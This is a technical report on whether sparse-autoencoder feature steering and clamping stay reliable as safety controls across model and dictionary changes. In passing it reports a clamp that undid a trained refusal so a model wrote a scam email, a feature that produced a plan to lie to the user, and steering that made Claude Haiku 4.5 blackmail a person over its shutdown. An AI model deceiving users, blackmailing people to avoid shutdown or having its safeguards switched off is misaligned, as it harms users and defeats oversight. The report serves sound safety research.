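# Feature clamping and steering as a safety control: does it stay reliable when the model changes?

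## What feature steering is and what counts as a new version

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. The operator picks a feature, a learned unit that tends to be active when a particular subject or style is present, and raises it, lowers it or holds it at a fixed strength. A developer might want to use this as a deployment-time control, an intervention in a live service that people rely on to enforce a behaviour, such as never writing scam emails. But developers also fine-tune models, replace them, and retrain the tools that find the features. After any of these changes, the control may no longer behave as it did in tests.

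### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps an activation vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

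Information moves only forward through the text. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the vector at the word "bar" cannot reflect whether the rest of the sentence is about closing times or metal. Editing the vector at one token can therefore affect later tokens but not earlier ones.

Steering rests on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that pushing the vector along a direction adds more of that concept to the model's computation. Models seem to store far more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A single number in the vector then helps represent many concepts, so finding the direction for any one of them takes some work.

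### The dictionary

A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), does that work. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few features out of many thousands or millions. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. For an activation vector x, the activation of feature i is

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up decoder directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its feature's activation, plus a constant vector b₀:

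x̂ = b₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their dictionaries to minimise, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises all feature activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models, uses a variant that sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active features. Neither objective includes a term for what a feature means. People or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them most.

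A feature's encoder and decoder directions are usually different vectors. The encoder direction is a detector, and a good detector may respond to cues that have little to do with the concept itself. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat the decoder direction as the feature's proper representation, and people steer with that vector.

The reconstruction error, r = x − x̂, is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is this error as a share of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance, so the features may have missed up to 35% of it.

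### Clamping and adding

Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c, whatever it would have been. Templeton and colleagues split x into the reconstruction and the error, put c in place of the feature's current activation a in the decoder's sum, and add the error back unchanged. They do this at every token. Since only one term of the sum is different, everything else cancels, and the new vector is

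x′ = x + (c − a)d

with d the feature's decoder direction. Additive steering instead adds the same multiple α of a direction everywhere:

x′ = x + αd

The direction in the additive formula can come from a dictionary, or it can be a steering vector computed as the difference between the model's average activations on prompts with the concept and on prompts without it.

In a small example of these formulas, the activation vector is x = (3, 1, 2), b₀ is zero, and two dictionary features are active. The first has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.5; the second has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). Clamping the second feature to 5 adds (5 − 2) times its direction, or (0, 1.8, 2.4), to x, which gives (3, 2.8, 4.4).

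On this token, additive steering with α = 3 gives the same result. On a token where the feature is inactive, the clamp adds five units of the direction and additive steering adds three. Where the feature's activation is already 6, the clamp subtracts one unit, while additive steering raises it to 9. The difference matters most for suppression, because a clamp to zero leaves the vector unchanged wherever the feature is inactive, whereas a negative α shifts it on every token.

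Clamping fixes only the feature's contribution to the sum. Running the encoder again on the edited vector would generally not return c, because the encoder and decoder directions differ. Later layers can also still counteract the edit.

Studies disagree on whether clamping or adding works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that clamping performed worse on average than adding on Gemma models. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) found that on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, clamping brought in the target concept more often than adding did, without reducing fluency. The two studies used different models and concepts, so the choice of formula probably needs to be tested for each control.

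### What is lost when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Some implementations do not add the error back. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass the edited reconstruction directly to the next part of the model. In the example above, the later layers would receive (2.5, 3, 4) instead of (3, 2.8, 4.4), without the part of the original vector that no feature captured.

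Swapping in the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse even when nobody clamps a feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the swap alone raised prediction loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token across nine open models. This means the probability the model gives to the actual next token falls by about 8% to 21% on (geometric) average. Exempting the single direction along which activations vary most removed 44% of the added loss for Qwen-2.5-7B, but 11% or less for the other eight models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, a much larger model, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute when the reconstruction came from a 16-million-feature dictionary.

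The error also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a remainder, and finds that each adds to the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size. Keeping the error is the sensible default for a live service. The clamp then has no effect on tokens where the feature already equals c, and any damage comes from the intended change.

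### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering is older than dictionaries. By Wu and colleagues' account, researchers were steering image generators with differences of averages in 2016. Others proposed steering vectors for language models in 2022, and safety researchers took the idea up from late 2023. What Templeton and colleagues added in May 2024 was scale. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. (Many of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens: about 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest.)

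They then clamped features and looked at what the model wrote. They gave each clamping strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the dictionary's training text.

| Feature | Clamped to | What the model wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | A description of itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3× | An error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5× | The output that faulty code would have given without its bug |
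| Unsafe code | 5× | C code with a buffer overflow |
| Scam emails | 10× | A scam email, after refusing the same request unclamped |
| Secrecy | 5× | A plan to lie to the user, in its scratchpad |
| Internal conflict | 2× | The word it had been asked to "forget", and a statement that it cannot forget |

The last row is the closest example in the table to a safety use, because without the clamp the model falsely agreed that it had forgotten the word. In the scam email example, by contrast, one clamp was enough to undo a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model, so anyone who can set clamps in a live service can also switch safeguards off.

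These are single outputs, and the paper gives no success rates for them. Templeton and colleagues note that one of the code results depended on details of the prompt. They also note that most effects needed values outside a feature's normal range, while values around 100× produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They write that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. They compared features with simple steering vectors, built from one or two examples, in seven cases. The vectors matched the features in two cases and failed in five, but the team had picked cases where the feature was already known to work.

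*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 critique, questions how well feature names fit. In Anthropic's own graph, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only when the feature is very active, which the critic roughly estimates is less than 10% of the times it is active at all. This matters little for a clamp at 10×, but it is a real concern for a clamp to zero, which also removes whatever the weak activations were doing.

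In the same week, Anthropic put a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours, calling it Golden Gate Claude. It suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. Anthropic stressed that it had not changed the prompt or fine-tuned the model. It called the intervention "precise" and "surgical", and warned users that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

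The demonstration showed that a single intervention could run in a public service, on whatever people typed, and visibly change most answers while leaving them readable. That was new for a production model. The demonstration did not test whether the intervention was reliable. Anthropic did not publish how often the bridge failed to appear in a conversation or how many answers got worse, though later in 2024 it measured side effects for features related to social bias. Nobody had a strong reason to try to defeat the clamp. The bridge was also meant to appear in unrelated answers, such as advice about $10, whereas in a safety control that would be a side effect.

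Louapre's reproduction, which used an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B instead of the bridge feature, provides some of the missing measurements. A second language model graded the answers to 400 instructions from 0 to 2 on whether they included the tower, followed the instruction and were fluent. With additive steering at the best strength Louapre could find, the average scores were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. Telling the model to mention the tower raised fluency to 1.55 and gave a combined score of 1.67, compared with 0.44 for steering. In this test, the effect was harder to produce cleanly than the public demonstration had made it look. However, Llama 3.1 8B is presumably much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and a better feature or a bigger model might do better.

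### Three kinds of version change

Golden Gate Claude ran on one model with one dictionary, and no one had to keep it working afterwards. A control in a live service has to keep working through three kinds of version change: retraining the dictionary, fine-tuning the model, and replacing the model with another.

Retraining the dictionary renumbers its features and may change which ones exist. The bridge feature was number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, but in a new dictionary that number will belong to an unrelated feature. The new dictionary may contain a close counterpart, split the concept into several features, or lack it entirely. Even two training runs that differ only in their random seed give partly different features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the safety-related features that Anthropic listed for its smallest and largest dictionaries and finds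 counterparts for only 7 of 22. The lists were not exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that features were lost, but it does show that a match can't be assumed.

However, retraining only the dictionary does not change a saved direction. Because the model is also unchanged, additive steering produces exactly what it produced before, and the old test results still hold. They also hold for a clamp if the operator has kept the feature's encoder direction, its constant and any threshold as well. If the dictionary keeps only the k strongest features on each token, the operator has to keep the whole encoder, because computing even one activation requires all of it, as Wu and colleagues note. The operator should also store the strength as a plain number, because "10× the maximum" means something else once the maximum comes from a different dictionary. The operator needs to re-validate the control,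 which means repeating its tests before relying on it again, only when switching to a feature from the new dictionary.

Fine-tuning can make the dictionary fit the model less well. The vectors keep the same number of dimensions, and training starts from the old weights, so the old directions may well keep much of their meaning. But the activations shift, so the encoder receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. If its estimate of a is wrong, the clamp changes the activations by the wrong amount. Additive steering avoids this error because it doesn't use the encoder. Both methods are still exposed to changes in the later layers, which may respond differently to the same push.

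Some mismatch is evidently tolerable. Wu and colleagues had no better dictionary available, so they steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with one made for the model before that tuning. Steering scored about 0.16 out of 2, compared with about 0.17 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, whose dictionary did match. Because the models differ and both scores are so low, the comparison can't show how much a given control loses from a mismatch.

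Replacing the model changes the activation space in which the saved direction was defined. Templeton and colleagues observe that the residual stream has, to a first approximation, no preferred set of axes. Two separately trained models can therefore store the same concept along unrelated directions, even if their activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. Often the number differs, and the saved direction cannot be added at all. The operator has to find the feature again in the new model, or learn a mapping from one space to the other, and then set the strength again and rerun all the tests. This report identifies a model by its weights, so a provider that puts a new model behind an old product name has replaced the model.

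### What a control must show

A demonstration needs only a striking effect, but a control first needs a known failure rate, which is how often the unwanted behaviour still occurs on the kind of prompts the service actually receives, including those from people trying to produce it. Failures include anti-steering, where the intervention moves the behaviour away from the target on a particular prompt. An average score can hide these failures. Louapre found that at a single setting, some prompts gave good results while others failed completely. Test size also matters, because 300 randomly drawn prompts without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

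It also needs bounded side effects, meaning that the model's other abilities and behaviours change only within limits agreed before testing. Additive steering and any clamp that holds a feature above zero act on practically every token, so their side effects reach all users, most of whom would never have asked for the scam email.

The third requirement is validity after a version change. Test results apply only to the weights, layer, direction, strength and, for a clamp, encoder that were tested. An operator who records all of these can tell which changes leave the results valid. Retraining the dictionary leaves them valid as long as the saved direction stays in use. After fine-tuning or a change of model, the failure rate and side effects are unknown until someone measures them again.

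## Choosing a feature that changes behaviour

A builder who wants a model to stop writing scam emails would probably start by searching the dictionary's labels for "scam" or "fraud". The search may return several features that look equally suitable, but some or all of them may have no effect on what the model writes when changed. A label describes the text in which a feature is active, not the effect of changing it.

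### Two features for "green"

A feature's label is often based on the tokens that the feature directly makes more likely, as well as the text snippets that activate it most. Researchers find these tokens with the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation vector.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a note from Anthropic, describes two features that looked similar but had different effects when suppressed. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Both features were active on the same token of the question and sat in similar middle layers. The text snippets that activated them most strongly were about green in computer code, and both features raised the probability of green-related tokens. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red",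 while suppressing Feature A left it unchanged.

Feature A turned out to concern green as a hex code, the notation web pages use for colours. When the team asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A builder who picked this feature by its label would have a control that works on web code but fails in conversation.

A label can also fit the text that activates a feature but misdescribe the effect of steering with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with features whose top-activating snippets suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative voice, and Gemma-2-2B began to write as a collective "we".

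Better labelling from natural text would not fully solve this. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are always equal in natural text, and the model's answer depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the answer perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which natural prompts never vary, no statistic computed from those prompts can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. To find out, the builder has to intervene, or at least examine how the rest of the model would respond.

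### Following the connections downstream

A feature in a middle layer affects the answer largely through features in later layers, so Goel and Turner's team looked at those. They measured how strongly each feature drives each later one, then weighted these connections by how the two features are active together in real text, so that connections that rarely matter in practice rank lower. Feature A's top connections were to features that predict the next digits of a hex code. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green".

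To test whether this helps in general, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 features. The features in a group looked alike, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score is the normalised rank of the correct one:

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Ranking the correct feature first scores 0, and ranking it second out of five scores 0.25. The team ran each ranking twice with the correct feature in each position of the list, to average out order effects.

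| What Opus saw about each feature | Normalised rank |
| --- | --- |
| Top snippets | 0.457 |
| Top snippets and top tokens | 0.446 |
| Top snippets and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the standard evidence was barely better than chance. Even the best condition placed the correct feature, on average, between second and third in a group of five. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. However, the team chose groups that were hard to tell apart, and labels may do better on ordinary candidates. I think the result supports using labels to choose which candidates to test first, but it is far too weak to justify skipping the tests.

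The note also describes a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refuses to take part. Of several similar-looking "desperation" features, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Adding that feature made the model blackmail the person, while adding the others had no effect.

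This method also requires inspecting features in later layers, so a dictionary for a single layer is not enough. Goel and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a dictionary but covers many layers.

### Contrasting prompt sets

Most searches start with two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The builder runs the model on both and scores each feature by how much its activation differs between them, for example in average strength or how often it is active. The builder then shortlists the k features with the highest scores. This takes little compute and reduces a dictionary of many thousands of features to a few hundred or fewer.

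The features this comparison finds depend on how the two sets of text differ. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, searched for refusal features by comparing harmful requests with neutral text, and kept the top 300. Those sets differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses, so the shortlist probably includes features that only detect dangerous subjects. For the scam control, it would make sense to compare requests for scam emails with requests for ordinary marketing emails, so that features for emails in general cancel out.

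Even with good sets, the scores are only a rough guide to which features steer well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried four scoring rules on tasks such as making text less toxic. Success rose as they steered with more of the top features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from those ranked 50 to 150, repeating this 32 times for each rule. Some of these mixtures beat the original top 100.

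Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in AxBench. They picked features by how well each one separated texts with and without a concept. This raised detection accuracy (the chance of scoring a text with the concept above one without it) from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains this by distinguishing features that detect something in the input from features that drive the output. For each feature, the paper starts from the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives. The feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list.

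For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature strongly. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With r its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

They computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and this pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One layer-8 feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature for hair, which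 had an output score of 0.81, produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of concept-related tokens in a 20-token continuation by about 0.4, from 0.5 or 0.6. This test is somewhat circular because the score and the test count the same tokens, but the rerun of AxBench described below avoids this problem. Computing an output score requires no examples of the concept. It takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or a little over a day for a dictionary of 16,000 features.

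The output score is likely to miss behaviours that have no characteristic words. For example, "urgent" and "prize" can appear in both scam and honest emails. Features that pass the filter also may not change behaviour. Khan and colleagues applied a similar filter to their refusal features. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of the 100 features that passed did not raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at any strength tried. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter removed none of the 300 candidates.

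One remedy is to follow the word filter with a direct measurement of each remaining feature's effect. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* to control reasoning strategies such as backtracking. They kept only features that raise the probability of a strategy's keywords, which removed over 99% of the dictionary, then ranked the features they had kept by how well each one controlled the strategy. They report over 15% better control than existing methods.

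Guo and colleagues estimate the effect from gradients instead. Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ the change that the intervention makes to the activations. The estimate is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F

where ∇F, the gradient, gives the sensitivity of F to each number in the activations. One backward pass through the model per prompt provides the gradient, and each feature then takes only a dot product. This requires a measurable target output, but the feature needs no word list.

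The tests of the gradient estimate covered four models and short-answer tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. The estimate gave the correct sign for the effect of removing a feature in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a regression on activations. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. The gradient estimate is only accurate for moderate changes. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, it was off by more than half its size for most features. Many of the Claude 3 Sonnet examples used clamps of 5× or 10×, so a builder who needs such strengths should use gradients only to shortlist features.

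### Adding a feature's neighbours

Dictionaries often split one concept across several features, some of which score low on the contrast sets. Liu and colleagues try to recover them in four steps:

1. Rank all features with an existing score and keep a pool larger than the number needed.
2. Go down the ranking, and for each feature add its nearest neighbours from the pool, meaning those with the most similar decoder directions.
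3. Stop when the combined set reaches the planned size.
4. Reduce each neighbour's strength in proportion to its similarity to the main features.

In tests with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, this improved success rates in every comparison, mostly by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.80% to 85.30%, for making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic, and the smallest was 0.02 points. Simply using ten times as many features made results worse.

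The method can't fix a bad starting list of features. The third-ranked feature for reducing toxicity on Gemma-2-2B had the label "medical test results and their implications", and its closest neighbour was about punctuation marks. The method also produces a mixture of many features, which is harder to explain than a single feature. The mixture is still a fixed vector, so an operator can save it like any other steering vector.

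Anyone who combines features needs to test the combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features they could suppress individually without harming performance on unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, the model's answers were reduced to placeholder text. They recommend testing single features, the full set together and random directions of matched size, each at several strengths. The random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction, rather than from the chosen features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds a screen that takes little compute and identifies features likely to disturb other behaviour.

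### Do dictionary features steer as well as simpler methods?

Choosing a feature carefully is worth the effort only if that feature can compete with a prompt, fine-tuning or a plain steering vector. AxBench was the first large comparison of these methods. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taking the concepts from labels that language models had written for dictionary features. The supervised methods got 144 training examples per concept. Each steered model then answered 10 everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose a strength and the other five to score the steering at that strength.

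GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, much as in Louapre's test. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Arad and colleagues later reran the dictionary part on Gemma-2-9B, with and without their output-score filter.

| Method | Average of all four layers | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
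| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Trained steering direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary feature, rerun without filter | – | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary feature, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a direction from labelled examples. Dictionary features performed far worse than both, and also worse than a difference of averages, which takes almost no computation. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the features' labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

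Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to feature selection, but the table supports this only in part. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain over AxBench was present before they filtered any features. They had used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drawn their own sample of instructions. Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the average. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept, while the other methods' scores still cover every concept.

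In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply to AxBench, claiming in its title that dictionaries can outperform simple baselines. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They dropped rare tags and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting remained better.

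The two studies differ in several ways, but selection seems to explain most of the change:

- **Strength.** Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, while they set it for each feature. But Wu and colleagues' paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so the real difference is smaller. The reply used 20 instructions instead of 10 and a more careful cross-validation.
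- **Formula.** The reply clamped features, while AxBench's main results came from adding. Clamping had roughly halved the score in AxBench (0.088 against 0.165), so it is an unlikely source of the gain.
- **Metric.** Both used the same three ratings from a GPT-4o model. The new labels were simpler, however, and prompting improved with them too.
- **Selection.** When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their old labels, scores stayed about as low as in AxBench. Features chosen by the new procedure did better than random ones even under the old labels. The output score added only a little.

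The new procedure selects concepts as well as features, because it starts from the dictionary and keeps whatever matches best. A builder starts from a behaviour, which the dictionary may not contain. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on the new labels, which helped prompting and might have helped LoRA too. They also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well, which fits Louapre's poor results with the Eiffel Tower on the same model.

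On the concept rating alone, their features scored almost as well as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and relevance. In one example, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned the user about excessive drinking, because a feature for alcohol was on. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

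Steering with many features at once appears to compare more favourably with plain steering vectors. Liu and colleagues report that four such methods, before adding neighbours, had success rates of 72% to 81% in reducing toxicity on Llama-2-7B, compared with 68% for a difference of means. The advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where the difference of means did slightly better than all four methods on one of the three tasks.

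These results don't settle how the methods compare on a safety task. In AxBench, a model scores well by bringing an unrelated topic into its answers, while a safety control more often has to keep something out. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also notes that few studies compare steering directly with fine-tuning. A builder should therefore compare the methods on the behaviour in question. The contrast sets used to find a feature can also be used to compute a difference of means, so that baseline takes almost no extra work. It helps to compare methods at strengths that shift the model's output by the same amount, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does. Otherwise one method may score better only because it was applied more strongly.

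### What to record about the chosen feature

A feature's number and label are not enough to find it again or to check that a replacement does the same job. Besides the model, layer, direction, encoder and strength, the builder should keep:

- **The contrast sets**, with the score and rank that the feature got on them. Running the same sets through a new dictionary gives a first list of possible counterparts.
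- **The feature's activations on a fixed sample of text**, along with its top snippets and top tokens. Another feature that is active in the same places is a candidate, though the "green" example shows that it may have a different effect.
- **Evidence of its effect**, such as the output score or gradient estimate and the strongest downstream features. The prompt and strength behind each figure belong in the record too.
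- **Prompts on which the intervention changes the answer, and similar prompts on which it doesn't**, with the answers. For Feature B above, the question about grass would be one of the first kind.
- **The rejected candidates** and what happened when the builder steered with them, so that nobody later mistakes one of them for the chosen feature.
- **The baselines**, including the prompt, the difference-of-means vector and the random directions, with their results.
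- **The judge model, its version and its instructions.** In the AxBench rerun at layer 31, the score for unfiltered features went from 0.140 to 0.387 under a different judge and a new sample of instructions. Without this entry, a later team could mistake a change in the grading for a change in the control.

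## Setting the strength and counting failures prompt by prompt

After choosing a feature, the builder has to decide on the layer, the strength, the formula, the tokens to act on, and whether to pass the activations through the dictionary. A setting with a good average effect can push a third of prompts the wrong way, so the builder also has to check the effect on each prompt.

### Layer

A dictionary usually covers one layer, so choosing a feature also fixes the layer, and comparing layers requires several dictionaries. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used a public set of dictionaries covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They had the impression that middle layers gave the best compromise between impact and control, though they did not measure this systematically. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little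 effect in late ones. But Arad and colleagues' output scores were highest in the last third of the Gemma-2 models, so the middle is only a starting point.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour and the model. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tried three layers per model in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. For refusal, one of their vectors failed least often at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8 of Mistral-7B, although the three models are about the same size.

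### Strength

Weak steering has no visible effect, and very strong steering ruins the text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out what happens between these extremes when a builder steers by adding a difference of means. They proved their results for a simplified model in which each concept is a fixed set of tokens, then checked them on eleven language models.

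As the strength α rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, so over some range of α the target tokens become more likely while the others become less likely. The chance that an answer contains the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. When α is near zero, the loss on ordinary text grows with α², so even gentle steering slightly reduces accuracy.

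At very high strengths, the model produces the same output whatever the user asked. It rescales its activation vector to a standard size before computing token probabilities, so once αv is much larger than everything else in the vector, only the direction of v affects those probabilities. This probably explains why Claude 3 Sonnet repeated a single token when Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around 100× their maximum.

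Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps:

1. Find the highest strength at which the text has not clearly degenerated.
2. Below that limit, choose the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the added loss within a fixed budget.

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which is to raise the strength in even steps and take the largest value up to which performance is still improving. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a single peak with dictionary features too, but sometimes used a different strength because the peak had worse side effects.

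The builder has to repeat this search for every feature. In Ronge and colleagues' examples, a coefficient of 2 was enough for a coffee feature, while they used 10 for sadness and 15 for hypothetical phrasing ("would have"). Khan and colleagues link part of this variation to the dictionary. A feature whose decoder direction had many near neighbours crossed their refusal threshold at a much lower strength than an isolated one.

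Even for one feature, the strength that works best differs between prompts, so any fixed strength is too weak for some and too strong for others. Scaling the strength to the typical size of the activations partly fixes this. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), this scaling got the best average rating from a judge model, but a fixed strength more often produced large changes.

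### Clamp or add

Clamping a feature to a value c adds (c − a) times the feature's direction to the activations, where a is the feature's current activation. Whether the clamp raises or lowers the feature therefore depends on how active it already is. Clamping to 10 adds 8 units when the feature is at 2 and subtracts 2 when it is at 12. The table gives the change, in units of the feature's direction, for this clamp and three alternatives.

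| Activation before | Clamp to 10 | Raise to at least 10 | Add 8 | Add twice the activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| 2 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +4 |
| 12 | −2 | 0 | +8 | +24 |

Suppose the feature promotes refusal and is most active on the most blatant requests for scam emails. The clamp then weakens it on those requests. Templeton and colleagues mostly avoided this by clamping far above the feature's normal range, but a builder who wants a moderate strength can't do that. A one-sided clamp solves the problem by raising the feature to 10 only where it is below 10. To suppress a feature, the builder would lower it only where it is above a ceiling.

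Adding a fixed amount always pushes in the same direction, but it pushes just as hard where the feature is already strong enough. For suppression, clamping to zero has the advantage of leaving tokens unchanged where the feature is inactive. Both methods can edit the original activations directly, so simpler code is almost the only reason to replace them with the dictionary's reconstruction, which loses the reconstruction error.

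Published strengths are hard to compare because papers use the word "clamping" for different formulas. Ronge and colleagues use it for adding a multiple of the feature's current output, as in the last column. Their appendix instead describes multiplying the feature's vector by a coefficient, which would be additive steering. Neither version fixes the activation at a set value, so the paper's coefficients should not be reused in a true clamp.

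### Which tokens to steer

Most methods steer every token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that act on only a few tokens of the prompt, such as the first two and the last two. The edits still affect later tokens because the model attends to the edited prompt as it generates them.

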